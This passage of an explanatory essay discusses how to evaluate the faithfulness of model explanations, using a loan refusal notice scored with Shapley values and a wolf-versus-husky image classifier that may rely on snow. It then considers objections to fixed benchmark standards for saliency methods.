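The same draft allows an explanation to express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification gives enough information to reach the decision, whether or not the system used that information. A map that highlights only the butterfly could therefore be a good justification for the label "cabbage butterfly" even if the network relied on the leaf. Anyone who uses these definitions to require faithful maps should ask for a rationale.

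American lending rules are stricter about accuracy, although they don't prescribe a test either. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lenders may choose among methods for selecting them. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance from 2022 that had explicitly applied this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty did not change.

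### A refused loan

The notice is a useful test of how far a legal setting can determine the choices in an evaluation. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for selecting the reasons given in the notice. The procedure groups related features into factors an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

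A common standard must first set the reference profile, because that choice can change which factor ranks first. Suppose a simple scorecard gives an applicant 10 points for income and 20 for credit history. Applicants who barely pass average 18 and 30 points, so this applicant falls short of them by 8 on income and 10 on history, and the notice should name history first. Very strong applicants average 35 and 32, so measured against them the gaps are 25 and 12, and income should come first.

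Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the application and should help applicants see where they fell short of qualifying. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

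Comparing the applicant with the approval line has weaker legal support than practical support, because the other official example uses the average of all applicants instead. A lender who followed that example could rank the reasons differently. The approval line is still the better comparison for the purpose of helping applicants.

The second choice is how to divide effects that several factors produce together, which the setting doesn't determine. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default (a measure of risk) by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of the other factors. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would include only missed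 payments and inquiries.

But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. This counts against dividing the effect, because if the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, just as neither the muzzle nor the tail does in the dog detector. The lender might then leave both off the notice, although together they explain much of the refusal.

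A lender could avoid the division by presenting two interacting factors as one reason. This would work for a few obvious pairs, but a complex model may have many interactions, and applicants would find a long list of combinations hard to use.

The rules don't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice needs the right factors but not the size of their contributions. An evaluation that penalised errors in the exact scores would be stricter than the rules require. Shanklin and colleagues leave it to later work to decide what response from the model should count in a notice's favour and how to combine the results.

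### A classifier that may rely on the background

The same steps work for an image classifier. Suppose a developer suspects that a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow. Just as the notice explains a refusal as opposed to an approval, the map should explain "wolf" as opposed to "husky", so a suitable output is the raw wolf score minus the raw husky score. The developer should replace the snow with a background that is common in the husky pictures, such as grass, because replacing snow with more snow would hide the fault.

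The developer must then decide how to treat overlapping evidence, and can start by measuring the output on four kinds of picture. The table gives made-up results for two networks.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 6 | 6 |
| Wolf on grass | 1 | 5 |
| Snow without an animal | 5 | 5 |
| Grass without an animal | 0 | 0 |

Network A depends heavily on the snow. Removing it lowers the output by 5, adding it to an empty picture raises the output by 5, and its Shapley value is also 5. For network B, the correct score for snow depends on the claim. It is 1 if the claim concerns removing the snow from a wolf picture, 5 if it concerns snow by itself, and 3 if it concerns the snow's share of the credit.

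A developer who expects wolves on grass can accept network B, because it still recognises them. One who expects huskies in snow should worry about both networks, because snow alone pushes the output towards "wolf". The correct score therefore depends on the expected use, which has to be specified before anyone compares saliency methods.

Pasting animals onto new backgrounds can disrupt a network too. As a control, the developer can paste the wolf onto a different snowy scene. If the output falls about as much as it does on grass, the pasting caused the drop and the four measurements are unreliable.

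Next, the developer needs test cases where the correct answer is known. One way to get them is to train two more networks of the same design, one on pictures in which every wolf stands in snow and every husky on grass, and the other on pictures in which each animal appears equally often on snow and on grass. The four measurements should confirm that only the first network depends strongly on snow. On most test pictures, a useful saliency method should then give the snow a larger share of the score in the first network's map than in the second's.

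Guided backpropagation might fail here, because it highlighted a hospital tag on X-rays even for a network that didn't use the tag. A program that highlights the animal without using either network should show no difference between the two, so the metric is faulty if it measures one.

The developer would repeat the comparison with new random seeds and report the share of pictures on which each method gave the right answer. The developer could then fairly claim a result about backgrounds in wolf and husky pictures, for this architecture and lightly updated versions of the network, but not about watermarks or X-rays.

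Once the developer has tested the model on the four kinds of picture, they no longer need a saliency map to check the original suspicion. The map is more useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of. But a method that reliably finds snow may still miss a small tag in the corner, so the developer should test the method on several kinds of planted fault, including small ones, before relying on it to find unexpected ones.

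### Two objections to a standard

A fixed standard gives researchers an incentive to tune their methods to the test, which can be easy. Many metrics alter the input and check how well the map predicts the new output. Rawal and colleagues show that for any such metric, a researcher can define a saliency method that returns the best-scoring map, as in the formula of Han and colleagues. If the metric uses squared error and Gaussian noise, the resulting method is essentially LIME, and it approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. Some popular methods therefore already optimise a metric that someone might use to judge them.

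Tuning a method to a metric is harmless when the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know. If a map is claimed to predict the effect of small changes, the map with the smallest prediction error is the right one. Tuning does harm when the metric is a proxy. A method tuned to deletion may select pixels whose replacement disrupts the network, and a method tuned to AXE could pick the features that best predict the output, whether or not the model uses them.

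A standard can limit how far researchers tune their methods to the test by keeping some known-answer cases secret. An organiser could publish the procedure for building networks with planted faults but create new networks for each round of testing. Researchers could still tune to the procedure, so the organiser would also have to vary the kind of fault between rounds.

Results are harder to compare when everyone designs a test for their own case. Scores from two studies aren't comparable if the studies make different claims about a saliency map, yet many published comparisons mix such scores without saying so. With a shared procedure, readers could at least see which studies made the same choices, pool those results, and keep the others separate.

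Researchers could make their results easier to compare if, alongside their own cases, every team tested its methods on the same two or three networks with known answers and compared them with the same random maps. If integrated gradients scored 0.9 on a common network in one laboratory and 0.6 in another, the settings or the code must differ, and the teams could find the cause before arguing about their own data. Scores on the common cases would not show which method is best for a hospital or a bank, but some teams would cite them for that purpose.
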